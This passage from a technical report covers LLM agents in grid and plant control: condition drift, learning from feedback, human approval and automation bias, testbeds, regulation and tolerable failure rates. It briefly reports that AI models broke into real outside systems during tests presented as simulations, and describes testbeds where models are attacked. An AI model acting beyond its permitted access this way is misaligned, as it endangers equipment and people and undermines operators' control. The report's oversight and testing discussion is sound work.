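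An operator can collect all four measures in a drill. For example, staff could trip a pump during a planned test, with a standby pump ready, and log when the fault began, when the agent reacted and when it reported success. A flow meter that the agent can't write to would show when flow resumed.

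## Changed operating conditions and learning from feedback

A pump drill shows how an agent recovers with the current pump, prices and model version. By next year some of these will have changed, and the result may no longer apply. An agent that learned from its own results could in principle adapt, but plants and grids provide poor feedback for learning.

### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example |
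|---|---|
| Inputs | A heat wave pushes cooling demand above anything in the test, or a refinery receives heavier crude oil |
| Equipment | Deposits build up in a heat exchanger, so opening the coolant valve removes less heat than before |
| Objectives and rules | A utility replaces its flat electricity price with hourly prices, or a regulator lowers a limit |
| Software around the agent | An upgraded historian returns five-minute averages instead of single readings |
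| The agent's model | A provider retires the tested version and sends requests to its successor |

Yuchen Xia notes that engineers have to reconfigure conventional automation by hand when products, resources or surroundings change. LLM agents could adapt more easily because they can read a description of the new situation. However, Ren and colleagues list weak adaptation to changing equipment and drifting data among the five main obstacles to using them in industry.

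Changed inputs can raise an agent's failure rate even if the agent works exactly as before. Its overall failure rate is

f = Σₖ wₖ × fₖ

where wₖ is the share of requests that arrive under condition k, and fₖ is the failure rate under that condition. Suppose the solar release agent fails on 1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of requests close to the voltage limit. During a spring test, 5% of requests are close to the limit, so the agent fails on about 2% overall (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%). In summer, half of them are close to the limit, and the rate rises to 10.5%.

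An operator who recorded the spring results separately for each condition can calculate the summer figure without a new test. This calculation doesn't work for the other kinds of change, because they alter fₖ itself. It also fails for conditions that never occurred in the test, such as a record heat wave or a grid larger than those tested. On the copied grids described earlier, agents scored the same on 100 and 1,000 buses but returned nothing on 10,000.

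### Cooling a building

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) changed the conditions step by step in *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control*. In their simulation, an office has a heat pump and a tank that stores cold. Every hour, a controller sets the heat pump's output and should fill the tank when electricity is cleanest. The main conventional method for comparison was model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

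Under normal conditions, the building emitted 60.8 kg of CO₂ over three days with the best possible schedule, 60.9 kg with either MPC or GPT-5 (the August 2025 version), and 67.5 kg with a reinforcement-learning controller trained on the task. With GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, it emitted 95.4 kg, more than the 85.9 kg it would have emitted with no tank.

The researchers then made the forecasts of cooling demand 5% to 12% too low during working hours. MPC was the only controller that failed to meet the demand, because it planned tightly around the false forecast. GPT-5 kept some cooling in reserve. However, the comparison was uneven because GPT-5's prompt included a warning about the forecasts and running figures for their error, while MPC received only the false forecasts. An engineer given the same warning could have added a safety margin to MPC. The test does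 show that a capable model can use a warning written in plain language.

Two larger changes followed, a bigger building in another region of Japan and then a different task, charging a home battery as cheaply as possible. These are the results as percentages above the best possible emissions or cost:

| Model | Original building | Bigger building, other region | Home battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
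| gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 14% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained on the original building | 0.7% | 2.6% | 28% |

GPT-5's performance barely changed under the new conditions. The small open model gpt-oss-20b kept most of the benefit of its training when only the numbers were different, but much less when the equipment worked differently. It filled the battery before sunrise and left too little room for free solar power. Model predictive control (MPC), a conventional optimiser, was tested only in the first building, and each change was tested in a single case, so the table can't show whether GPT-5 adapts better than a conventional optimiser.

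Results were more mixed in a building that was harder to control. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), by the same three researchers, each controller ran the fan, cooling valve and air dampers of four zones for five summer days. In the first four rows below, the language models had not been trained on the building. The reinforcement-learning controller had been trained on the previous July's weather.

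| Controller | Electricity, compared with rules | Time at the right temperature | Time within the CO₂ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on an industry guideline | – | 90.1% | 97.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | −4.5% | 97.6% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5 | −6.9% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.6% | 83.0% | 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b after training | +6.3% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5 used the least electricity, but it also drew in 7.8% less outdoor air than the rules did, and indoor CO₂ exceeded the limit more often. The wording of the limit may be partly responsible. Early prompts gave only a target of 1,000 parts per million, and GPT-5 held the level near 900. The researchers then added an upper limit of 1,050. They did not test the effect of this addition separately, but an operator should treat an edited limit in a prompt as a change to the controller.

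There is much less evidence from real buildings. According to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, it comes mainly from one office programme, which reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks with a person in the loop. That period is too short to cover a full year of weather or slower changes such as compressor wear.

### A distillation column and a wheat field

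A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and its behaviour changes with the amount and composition of the feed. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulated a column at 16 combinations of feed flow and composition away from its normal operating point. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash set new purity targets every five minutes, and MPC adjusted the flows to reach them. The paper compared this arrangement with MPC alone by total purity error over time. The figures below are the levels that 95% of runs stayed under.

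| Test | Agent with MPC | MPC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Column starts far from its purity targets | 58.55 | 162.08 |
| Column starts on target, then the feed changes | 3.90 | 0.38 |

The agent cut the error by almost two thirds when the column had to recover from an unusual state. The simplified model inside MPC is least accurate in that situation, so replanning the targets helps. When the column only had to stay on target, the agent increased the error tenfold. In a smaller test at the normal operating point, adding the agent to ordinary PID controllers gave worse results than PID alone for every disturbance.

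Much of the damage occurred because the agent began to use the column's current, drifting purity as its new target. This happened in six of ten runs at the highest feed flow and richest feed. In one case, the lighter liquid made up 69% of the bottom product, where the target was 1%. A digital-twin check limited the drift but did not prevent it, because each small step looked safe on its own. At a low feed flow, the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so the same check rejected the agent's first proposal in all 50 runs and the column could not operate. An action check therefore needs to be retested when conditions change, just as the agent does.

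Rosenthal also repeated the 16-point tests with another model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. It finished only 33 of 800 runs that started far from target, the task at which the DeepSeek agent had beaten MPC. An operator who relied on the DeepSeek results and switched to Nemotron would have lost the main reason for using an agent.

*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) compares a team of agents running on GPT-5.6 with a reinforcement-learning controller that had trained at one site, with one year's weather. The agents watered and fertilised simulated wheat for 241 days.

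| | LLM agents | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training site | 4,152 kg per hectare | 5,976 |
| Different site, soil and weather | 6,519 | 110 |

The trained controller outperformed the agents at the site where it was trained but grew almost nothing at the other site, although it applied more than six times as much nitrogen as the agents did. However, a controller trained on only one season at one site is a weak baseline, and training on varied weather would probably have helped it a great deal. The agents' higher yield at the second site doesn't mean that the change improved their performance, because they had trained at neither site and the second may suit wheat better.

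These tests, all of them simulations, support using conventional control to keep the plant steady and an agent to replan when the situation is unfamiliar. Factory tests that compare measurements from before and after a change are harder to find.

### When the neighbours adopt AI too

An agent's operating environment also includes other companies' agents. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens to a grid as more of its operators adopt AI.

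The grid is an abstract game with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each player pursues its own profit but pays a penalty if supply and demand don't match. The players take turns, and each picks option a with a probability proportional to

exp(T × u(a))

where u(a) is the player's payoff from that option, and T sets how strongly it favours the best one. Even a good player therefore makes a bad choice now and then. Players without AI consider only options close to their present one, while players with AI consider all of them.

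The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve players of each kind and ran each setting 50 times. With one adopter of each kind, the grid's total benefit rose slowly and steadily. With a few more, it reached its highest level sooner and mostly stayed there. With many adopters, it rose faster still, but in a growing number of runs it then fell to a far lower level. In the unmodified game, where every player could consider all options, no run that settled at this lower level recovered.

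The size of the mistakes explains the decline. A player with the full range of options can change its output so much that the others cannot compensate, whereas a player limited to nearby options can make only a small error, which the next player can correct. When the AI players were also limited to nearby options, the runs settled at a stable level, below the best but well above the worst. Other advantages, such as faster decisions or fewer lost connections, caused no comparable decline on their own.

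The paper supports a narrower claim than RAND's public description, which presented the work as simulations of "a working power grid" in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. In the game, no player interprets another's moves, and the players without AI are the ones who stabilize it. The AI players are ordinary players with a longer list of options and the same rate of random error, not language models. A careful real agent might well make fewer errors, but the game's players err independently, while real agents that share a model could all make the same mistake at the same time.

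Tapia and colleagues stress that the result depends on one algorithm and one set of parameters, but it still shows a gap in ordinary acceptance tests. A utility that tests its agent while few neighbours have one learns little about how the agent will behave on a grid where most do. Limiting how far an agent may move in one step is a simple precaution.

### Four ways to learn from results

If conditions keep changing, it seems natural to let the agent learn. Developers have four main ways to do this.

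| Method | Feedback that enters | What changes | How fast | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction within a task | Tool results, simulations, new readings | The text the model is working from | Seconds to hours | It disappears when the task ends |
| Stored memories or procedures | Confirmed failures, users' comments | Notes that the agent reads later | By the next session | Delete the note |
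| Automatic prompt optimisation | Scores from many trial runs | The agent's standing instructions | After a batch of trials | Restore the old prompt |
| Further training | Scores or model answers | The model's weights | Hours to weeks | Reload the old weights |

Correction within a task is the most common form of learning from feedback. GridDebugAgent, a grid tool that Rojas and colleagues describe, simulates the loss of a line, finds the voltage too high at two buses, lowers the generators' voltage settings and runs the power flow again to confirm that no limit is broken. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a similar loop for tuning the controllers of machines that process material in long rolls. The model studies a simulated response, adjusts the settings and tries again.

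In the plant-recovery puzzles described earlier, such feedback let GPT-4o mini correct all its invalid plans. The wheat agents also corrected themselves, though their evidence took longer to arrive. After a dose of potassium raised the level in the soil from 0.138 to 1.284, a reviewing agent advised against another dose, and the team applied a little nitrogen instead. Kaushik and colleagues did not run the team without the reviewer, so nobody knows how much the reviewer contributed to the harvest. An agent that learns only from feedback during a task starts the next one with no memory of its mistake.

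*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a power-flow agent that carries lessons between sessions in a file of rules drawn from its failures. After each failure, the program checks the user's request, the error message and people's complaints against a library of known patterns. If any of the three matches, the program adds the corresponding advice to the file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. One common failure is loading a built-in test grid when the user has uploaded their own, and a rule for this case can be to use the uploaded file's exact name.

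Because the rules are plain text, an engineer can read them and delete a bad one. But when two sites merge their files, the program keeps the active rules from both, so a bad rule can spread. PFAgent also has the advantage that broken code fails immediately, for a reason a program can check. There appears to be no measured case of an agent's stored memories of real operating results improving its later decisions in a plant or on a grid.

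In automatic prompt optimisation, a program runs the agent on trial tasks, has a language model rewrite the instructions based on the results, and keeps the versions that score best. No measured result seems to exist for an industrial plant or a public grid. The nearest is the smart-home test described earlier, where the new prompt saved battery but left critical devices with less power. Manual editing can work well when somebody understands the fault. Rosenthal added one line to the distillation agent's prompt to clarify which purity it had to aim for. Before the change, the target drifted in six runs in ten, and afterwards it drifted in none.

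Further training changes the model itself, and the cold-store study is the clearest success. Shioda and colleagues took 30 situations and had a solver calculate Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. They turned these values into rewards:

r(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′) / τ)

The rewards for all actions in a situation add up to 1, and a small value of the parameter τ gives nearly all of the reward to the best action. The model answered each prompt several times, and training made the better-rewarded answers more likely. Emissions on later days fell from 70.5 kg to 61.2 kg. After training, the model chose well more consistently but had not discovered a new strategy. When the researchers let the untrained model answer ten times at each step and picked the best answer whenever it appeared, the schedule was the same before and after training.

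In training, the model also learned only what the reward measured. The solver had assumed perfect forecasts, and the trained model still treated forecasts as exact even when its prompt included a statement that they were wrong.

The same approach failed on the four-zone building. The researchers trained the model for 52 hours on a powerful graphics processor, scoring each proposed command by simulating the rest of the day. Before training, the building used 5.6% more electricity under the model than under the rule-based controller; afterward, it used 6.3% more. This is probably because the model could not predict how a command would affect temperature and CO₂, so it seldom proposed a good command for training to reinforce. This was a single training run, and another might do better. In DiagnosticIQ, by contrast, extra training on one type of equipment improved answers about other types.

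Both building studies trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged, so an operator could remove the additions and return to the earlier version. Restoring an earlier prompt or earlier weights does not reverse what the agent did in the meantime. If it postponed pump repairs, for example, they would still need to be done.

### Why good results can teach bad habits

The successful training run used the true value of every action, including those the controller did not take, which no plant can provide. Feedback from operations contains much less information. For example, suppose an agent that schedules repairs finds early wear in a pump bearing. Repairing it now means stopping the line, at a cost of $5,000. Waiting for the planned shutdown in three months avoids that cost but carries a 5% risk of a breakdown that costs $200,000. The expected loss from waiting is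 $10,000 (5% of $200,000), so the agent should repair the pump now.

If the agent postpones a repair and nothing breaks, the maintenance records show only a saving of $5,000. If it does this with ten pumps, each with a 5% chance of failing, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none fails and the records show savings of $50,000. An agent that learns from those records will conclude that postponing is right, and the more it postpones, the more often it will see the same result. Over many pumps, however, each postponed repair still loses an average of $5,000.

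Delayed feedback makes it harder for an agent to learn that postponing a repair was a mistake. By the time a pump fails, the agent may have postponed dozens of other repairs because the early postponements caused no failures. The failure will also have other possible explanations, such as a new lubricant or an unusually hot month, and a technician may record one of these as the cause.

An agent that replaces a bearing today gets no feedback on whether the old one would have lasted until the shutdown. Maintenance records can also make postponement look safer than it is, because engineers tend to postpone mild cases and repair serious ones immediately. An agent that learns from these records without accounting for severity may postpone serious cases too.

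Researchers studying the four-zone building found a related problem under ideal conditions. To score commands with less computation, they considered using a trained program that estimates how well the rest of the day will go. Over 470 commands, its estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated results. Yet it picked the best command in only seven of 30 situations, compared with about two expected from guessing. A day's result probably depends far more on the starting situation than on one five-minute command, so a program can predict accurately which days will go well and still be poor at choosing the next command. An agent that judges itself by the monthly energy bill has the same difficulty, because the weather affects the bill more than the agent's decisions do.

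One remedy would be to try the other option deliberately, but *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a field study of heating and cooling in homes, names the risk of such exploration as a major obstacle to learning in live buildings. In a plant, it would mean leaving worn bearings in place to collect data, which few managers would accept. It is safer to have a technician measure the wear on every bearing that is removed. The agent then gets evidence within days about whether each repair was necessary, without waiting for a breakdown. Even then, *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) points out that a better score does not guarantee a safe or robust controller.

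### Frozen or learning?

An operator can freeze the agent, keeping its model, prompt, memory and tools fixed between tests, or let it learn continually. The argument for continual learning is that the plant will change whatever the operator does. As equipment wears and new products are introduced, a frozen agent gradually becomes less suited to the plant, and someone has to notice the mismatch, diagnose it and pay for an update. For this reason, Ren and colleagues expect industrial agents to move from fixed training to what they call adaptive evolution. Thirty well-chosen examples were enough to change the cold-store model substantially.

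The argument for freezing an agent is that a test result applies only to the version tested. If the agent rewrites its own notes every night, by the end of the week it is no longer the version that passed. After an incident, investigators also need to know exactly what the agent had learned by that day. The pump example suggests that unsupervised learning will often go wrong in the most dangerous direction, towards taking risks that have not yet caused harm.

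A frozen agent can still adapt, because it reads current measurements, prices and limits and can correct itself within a task. GPT-5 handled the bigger building and the battery with no change to its weights. For any agent whose mistakes could damage equipment, the better choice at present is therefore to freeze it and collect proposed lessons separately, so that an engineer can review them and release them together as a new version. Continual learning is easier to defend where feedback is quick and unambiguous and errors do little harm, as with PFAgent's broken code. The case for freezing would weaken if tests on real equipment showed that an agent's own lessons kept improving its decisions over several seasons.

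Freezing a model is difficult when another company hosts it. Rosenthal warns that providers of closed models retire named versions and may alter a model without notice. Open models can also behave unexpectedly on another company's computers. Rosenthal requested answers without extended reasoning, but the hosting company's software did not apply the setting and the model reasoned anyway. Temperature settings can also affect reliability. In screening runs for the Nemotron model, errors stayed near zero up to a temperature of 0.6 and rose sharply at 0.8. An operator therefore has to record the host and the settings along with the model's name.

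Operators should retest an agent after every change to the model, prompt, stored rules, tools or equipment, and at regular intervals to catch slow changes that nobody announces. They should compare results case by case because an unchanged average can hide new failures. For example, if the old and new versions both get 190 of 200 saved cases right, the new version may have fixed eight old failures and introduced eight others. Staff would then have learned to trust the agent in eight situations that it now gets wrong. Each case needs several runs to separate a real change from ordinary randomness. The saved cases should include past incidents and, as equipment ages, recent data so that the tests reflect the plant's current condition.

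Before the new version takes over, the operator can run it beside the old one for a few weeks without letting it act, and have engineers review the decisions on which the two differ. Monitoring has to continue afterwards and cover the decisions themselves. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) reports that in a 15-day trial of software agents, the agents' work could deteriorate while the usual measures of computer health stayed normal. This is weak evidence, because Liu's company developed the monitoring system in that trial, but quiet faults are known to work the same way. If an agent gives wrong answers promptly, a program that only checks whether it answers will not detect the problem.

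## Human approval, current use and rules

Most organisations that plan to use AI in a control room rely on a person to judge whether its answers are right. The protection this gives depends on what the agent does and what the person can check.

### What is running in late 2026

No operator appears to have published a case in which an LLM agent sends commands to a public grid or a process plant without human approval. Utilities mostly describe AI that forecasts, inspects or sorts data, and little of it is clearly an LLM agent. Operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as decision support, with people making the decisions.

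The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is preparing a more ambitious test with Amazon Web Services. According to AZoM, PNNL's grid experts will run scenarios such as hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks in the laboratory's operations centre, on a secure Amazon cloud system. The tools being tested are "neuro-symbolic", meaning they combine a learned model with explicit knowledge, in this case the physics of electricity. PNNL wants them to sort data and inform a person's decision. During a wildfire, for example, they could help an operator decide which lines to shut off. The announcement contains no results.

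Yggdrasil, an oil and gas project in the Norwegian North Sea, is still planning its use of AI, although some descriptions suggest it is further along. Production is due to begin in 2027. Aker BP will run the project's three platforms from a control room in Stavanger and hopes eventually to start them with a single button. The planned AI would flag anomalies, rank jobs and draft shift plans, and operators would keep final authority. This account comes from an article in POWER, a trade magazine, by a vice president of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems. He argues that a program whose answers vary slightly from run to run may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant, where one mistake during a restart can mean a week of lost production.

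In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them for grid operations. In one, Siemens Energy, the Orlando Utilities Commission, a national laboratory and a university will build a prototype that suggests which grid components to switch to relieve congestion, and operators will review every suggestion. Another award went to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine". According to POWER, nearly all the awards fund a first phase that only has to show whether the idea works.

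The best information on working systems may soon come from New York. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes some of the known uses. The commission defines AI broadly enough to include an ordinary forecasting model, so a utility with a long list may still have few agents.

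| Operator or laboratory | Task | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con Edison | Customer service, inspections, early signs of equipment trouble | Not stated | In use |
| National Grid (New York) | Finding spare capacity for large new customers | Not stated | In use |
| New York Power Authority | Analysing drone data on vegetation near lines | Not stated | In use |
| PNNL and Amazon | Advice during storms, fires and attacks | Advisory | Tests announced |
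| Orlando Utilities Commission and Siemens Energy | Ranking switching options | Advisory | First-phase research |
| Aker BP, Yggdrasil | Alerts, job lists, shift plans | Advisory | Planned |

None of these accounts reports the AI's error rate or how often staff rejected its advice. The closest to a published operating result is the short office cooling programme mentioned earlier.

### What an approver can catch

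A person is most useful as a check when they know something the agent doesn't. A shift engineer may remember that a crew is working on a line, or hear that a pump is running rough. Engineers can also spot a command for the wrong machine, or one that nobody has ever given on that site. Requiring approval also slows the agent, which limits how many bad commands it can issue before somebody notices.

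The first constraint on human approval is time. In the simulated acetone plant described earlier, one pump failure left about five minutes between detection and a shutdown, and an engineer's review would have to fit into that time along with the rest of the response. On the grid, data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, and PNNL's researchers say people cannot work at that speed. For events this fast, a person can only approve limits in advance and let conventional automation act within them.

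Even when each decision can be made slowly, there may be too many of them. An engineer who receives 120 requests in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each if they do nothing else. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, so the engineer could not independently verify every solar release. Many operators already have too much to look at. In a CIGRE technical brochure, an international working group of grid engineers lists data overload and operators' rising cognitive load among the problems AI might ease. An agent may reduce this load by sorting alarms, but it adds to the load if it asks for approval every few minutes.

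People also check less carefully when a system is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flight task in which students watched a set of gauges. All the students were told that the gauges were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events the aid was set to miss, compared with 59% for students who had it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time. Students may be more trusting than engineers, but related tests on professional airline pilots found the same two kinds of error.

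Controlled trials of control-room staff working with an LLM are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave doctors written cases with a model's advice. Doctors who received advice with planted errors in half the cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who received advice with none, although all had been trained to use AI. This shows that trained professionals will accept some of a model's errors even with the full case in front of them. No group worked without advice, so the trial didn't test whether the doctors would have done better alone.

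Operators can also lose the ability to check an agent's work. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The problem could be worse in a control room, because operators need their manual skills most when the agent has failed and the plant is already in trouble.

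### Approving on the agent's own evidence

Human approval does not help if the approver has no way to see the mistake. In the solar example, even a careful engineer would approve the unsafe release, as the automated check did, if they saw only the false estimate and the predicted rise.

A simple formula shows how attention and evidence combine. Suppose the agent makes a bad proposal on a share f of requests. A share s of those leaves no trace in anything the approver sees, and the approver catches a share c of the rest. The rate of bad commands that reach the equipment is then

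r = f × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

In a hypothetical case, an agent is wrong on 2% of requests, half of its errors are invisible to the approver, and the approver catches 35% of the visible ones. That 35% is roughly the rate at which the students in Skitka's study resisted wrong advice.

| | Half of errors invisible | A tenth of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Approver catches 35% of visible errors | 1.65% | 1.37% |
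| Approver catches 90% of visible errors | 1.10% | 0.38% |

In the first cell, human approval removes fewer than a fifth of the bad commands. A far more attentive approver or an independent meter on the screen helps, but a large improvement requires both. The inputs here are illustrative, and an operator would have to measure its own.

The agent's failure rate is the easiest of the three to measure. To measure c, a supervisor can insert proposals known to be bad, block them from reaching the equipment, and count how many the approvers reject. Airport security similarly uses software to add images of weapons to X-ray scans. Planted errors also make bad proposals less rare, which should help staff stay alert. The share of proposals that operators accept is a much poorer measure, because people accept wrong advice too. This is a weakness in the Orlando project's stated aim of showing that AI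 can give faster recommendations that operators will accept.

The agent's recommendation may influence engineers less if they read the independent meter and form a view before seeing it. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They also advise owners to find out how many false alarms a system produces for each real one. An engineer who has dismissed 40 false warnings in a week is unlikely to study the next one closely.

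### Testing agents before they reach a plant

In April 2026 the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened Mjölnir, a testbed where utilities and vendors can upload an AI model and attack it. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak data, and users can compare models on the same attacks.

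Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends this to LLMs and agents in power systems and operational technology (OT). The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that it was built because ordinary benchmarks change only the model, while an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it works on. The grid tests described earlier support this, since one model scored 34 points lower when it ran in a different program.

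Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test. In configuration transfer, the user changes one or more components, such as the prompt or a tool, and measures the effect. A utility could use this to check whether a new version of its data historian makes the agent worse. In limit discovery, the scenario gets harder until the agent fails. For the solar task, the user might gradually raise the error in the recorded line ratings to find where unsafe approvals begin. An operator can use that threshold to judge how accurate the records have to be. The department's announcement of the tool includes no results for particular models.

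A testbed is only safe if it is separate from the plant. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Many industrial test systems take live data from the plant they imitate, and if that connection can also carry commands, an agent practising on the digital twin could operate a real valve. A one-way gateway that blocks commands to the plant is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction in the prompt.

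### Guidance from the security agencies

The joint guidance on AI in OT that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025 has the backing of nine agencies in seven countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It creates no legal duties. In general, the agencies advise keeping LLMs out of safety decisions and involving a person in active control.

The agencies recommend testing an agent first on dedicated infrastructure, where simple simulations allow quick repeats, and then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached. The agent should enter production only after both stages, and then for further testing.

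The agencies' advice on fallback is more demanding. Owners should set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and write procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI when it fails. These procedures only work if the plant keeps its conventional controls in working order and retains staff who understand them. The agencies also want vendor contracts to let the operator switch AI features off, and want vendors to report any sign that a product can give improper advice.

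The agencies suggest adding points where a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold or a reading from an alternative sensor. They also say logs should record the agent's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from those of staff and other machines. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly concern IT, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications used in OT.

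### What grid-reliability bodies have done

NERC enforces mandatory security rules for the North American grid, known as the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. None appears to have been written for AI agents. In a roadmap described by the American Public Power Association, NERC acknowledges that the operating environment is changing faster than it can develop standards.

The CIP-010 rule already affects agents. It requires utilities to keep a baseline of each covered system's software and settings, and to control changes to it. But a vendor can update a hosted model without changing anything on the utility's computers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that the tool's behaviour can then change without the utility's change process detecting it. Ampyx sells advice on these rules, so it has a financial interest in the problem, but Rosenthal's experience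 with hosted models supports the warning. A utility can largely address this by recording the model version and requiring the vendor by contract to give notice of updates.

NERC has also joined SAFERai.power, a voluntary programme run by EPRI. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the programme will sort uses of AI by risk and autonomy, list ways they can fail, and provide a free toolkit for assessing them. Vendors and utilities would each document the risks on their side. Members include PJM and MISO, two of the largest US grid operators, as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA. If the members adopt a common format, a utility could compare products on the same evidence, which the accounts of current deployments do not allow.

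### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the only binding rules here that could dictate how an agent is designed. Its AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these uses are high-risk because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt the economy.

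These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them days before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.
- **2 August 2030** as the final date for systems intended for public authorities.

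The European Commission will write the equivalent requirements for factory machinery into the EU's machinery law, also by 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A system on the market before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. This suits a conventional controller that stays the same for 15 years, but for an agent whose model changes every few months, the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant design change.

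The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes from the intended-purpose test systems meant only for tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation.

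Most maintenance assistants would probably fall outside. The solar release agent is harder to classify because its purpose is to optimise the use of solar power, but a bad release can raise the voltage enough to damage customers' equipment. Orrick reads the amended law as still covering systems whose malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to Cuatrecasas's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines from before the amendment count an infrastructure system only if it directly protects physical integrity, and exclude functions that only inform or optimise. The guidelines are not binding, so an operator with a borderline agent would be wise to prepare for the stricter reading.

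An AI program sold as a safeguard against dangerous commands fits the definition much better than the agent it supervises. The Act could therefore place stricter requirements on the safeguard than on the agent, which may encourage developers to build safeguards from fixed rules that do not count as AI.

Adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A general clause excluding high-risk uses does not do so either if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, so that the people in charge can override the system or stop it safely. The design must also help these people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

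| | Force | Testing | Fallback | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | Test systems first, production last | Return to conventional or manual control at set thresholds | A person in the loop for active control |
| New York order | Binding now | Utilities disclose their procedures | Utilities disclose their procedures | Utilities disclose their procedures |
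| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | Robust design, which may include backup or fail-safe plans | People able to override and stop the system |

None of the three sets a failure rate that an agent must meet. The Act comes closest to a numerical requirement, but it leaves the provider to choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

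## Which failure rates to require, and how to show them

Since no current rule sets a failure rate, each operator has to work out its own. The sensible starting point is the harm that a wrong decision could do. If an operator can tolerate F harmful events a year, and a mistake would cause one on D occasions a year, the highest tolerable failure rate per demand is

p = F / D

*Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) derives this ratio for protective equipment such as emergency trips. It explains IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard does not set a value for F, because what people will tolerate depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, and what the law and the regulator require.

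These are the results for three tasks, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Task | Event to limit | Tolerable events a year | Occasions a year | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance advice | Needless technician visit | 95 | 1,900 | 5% |
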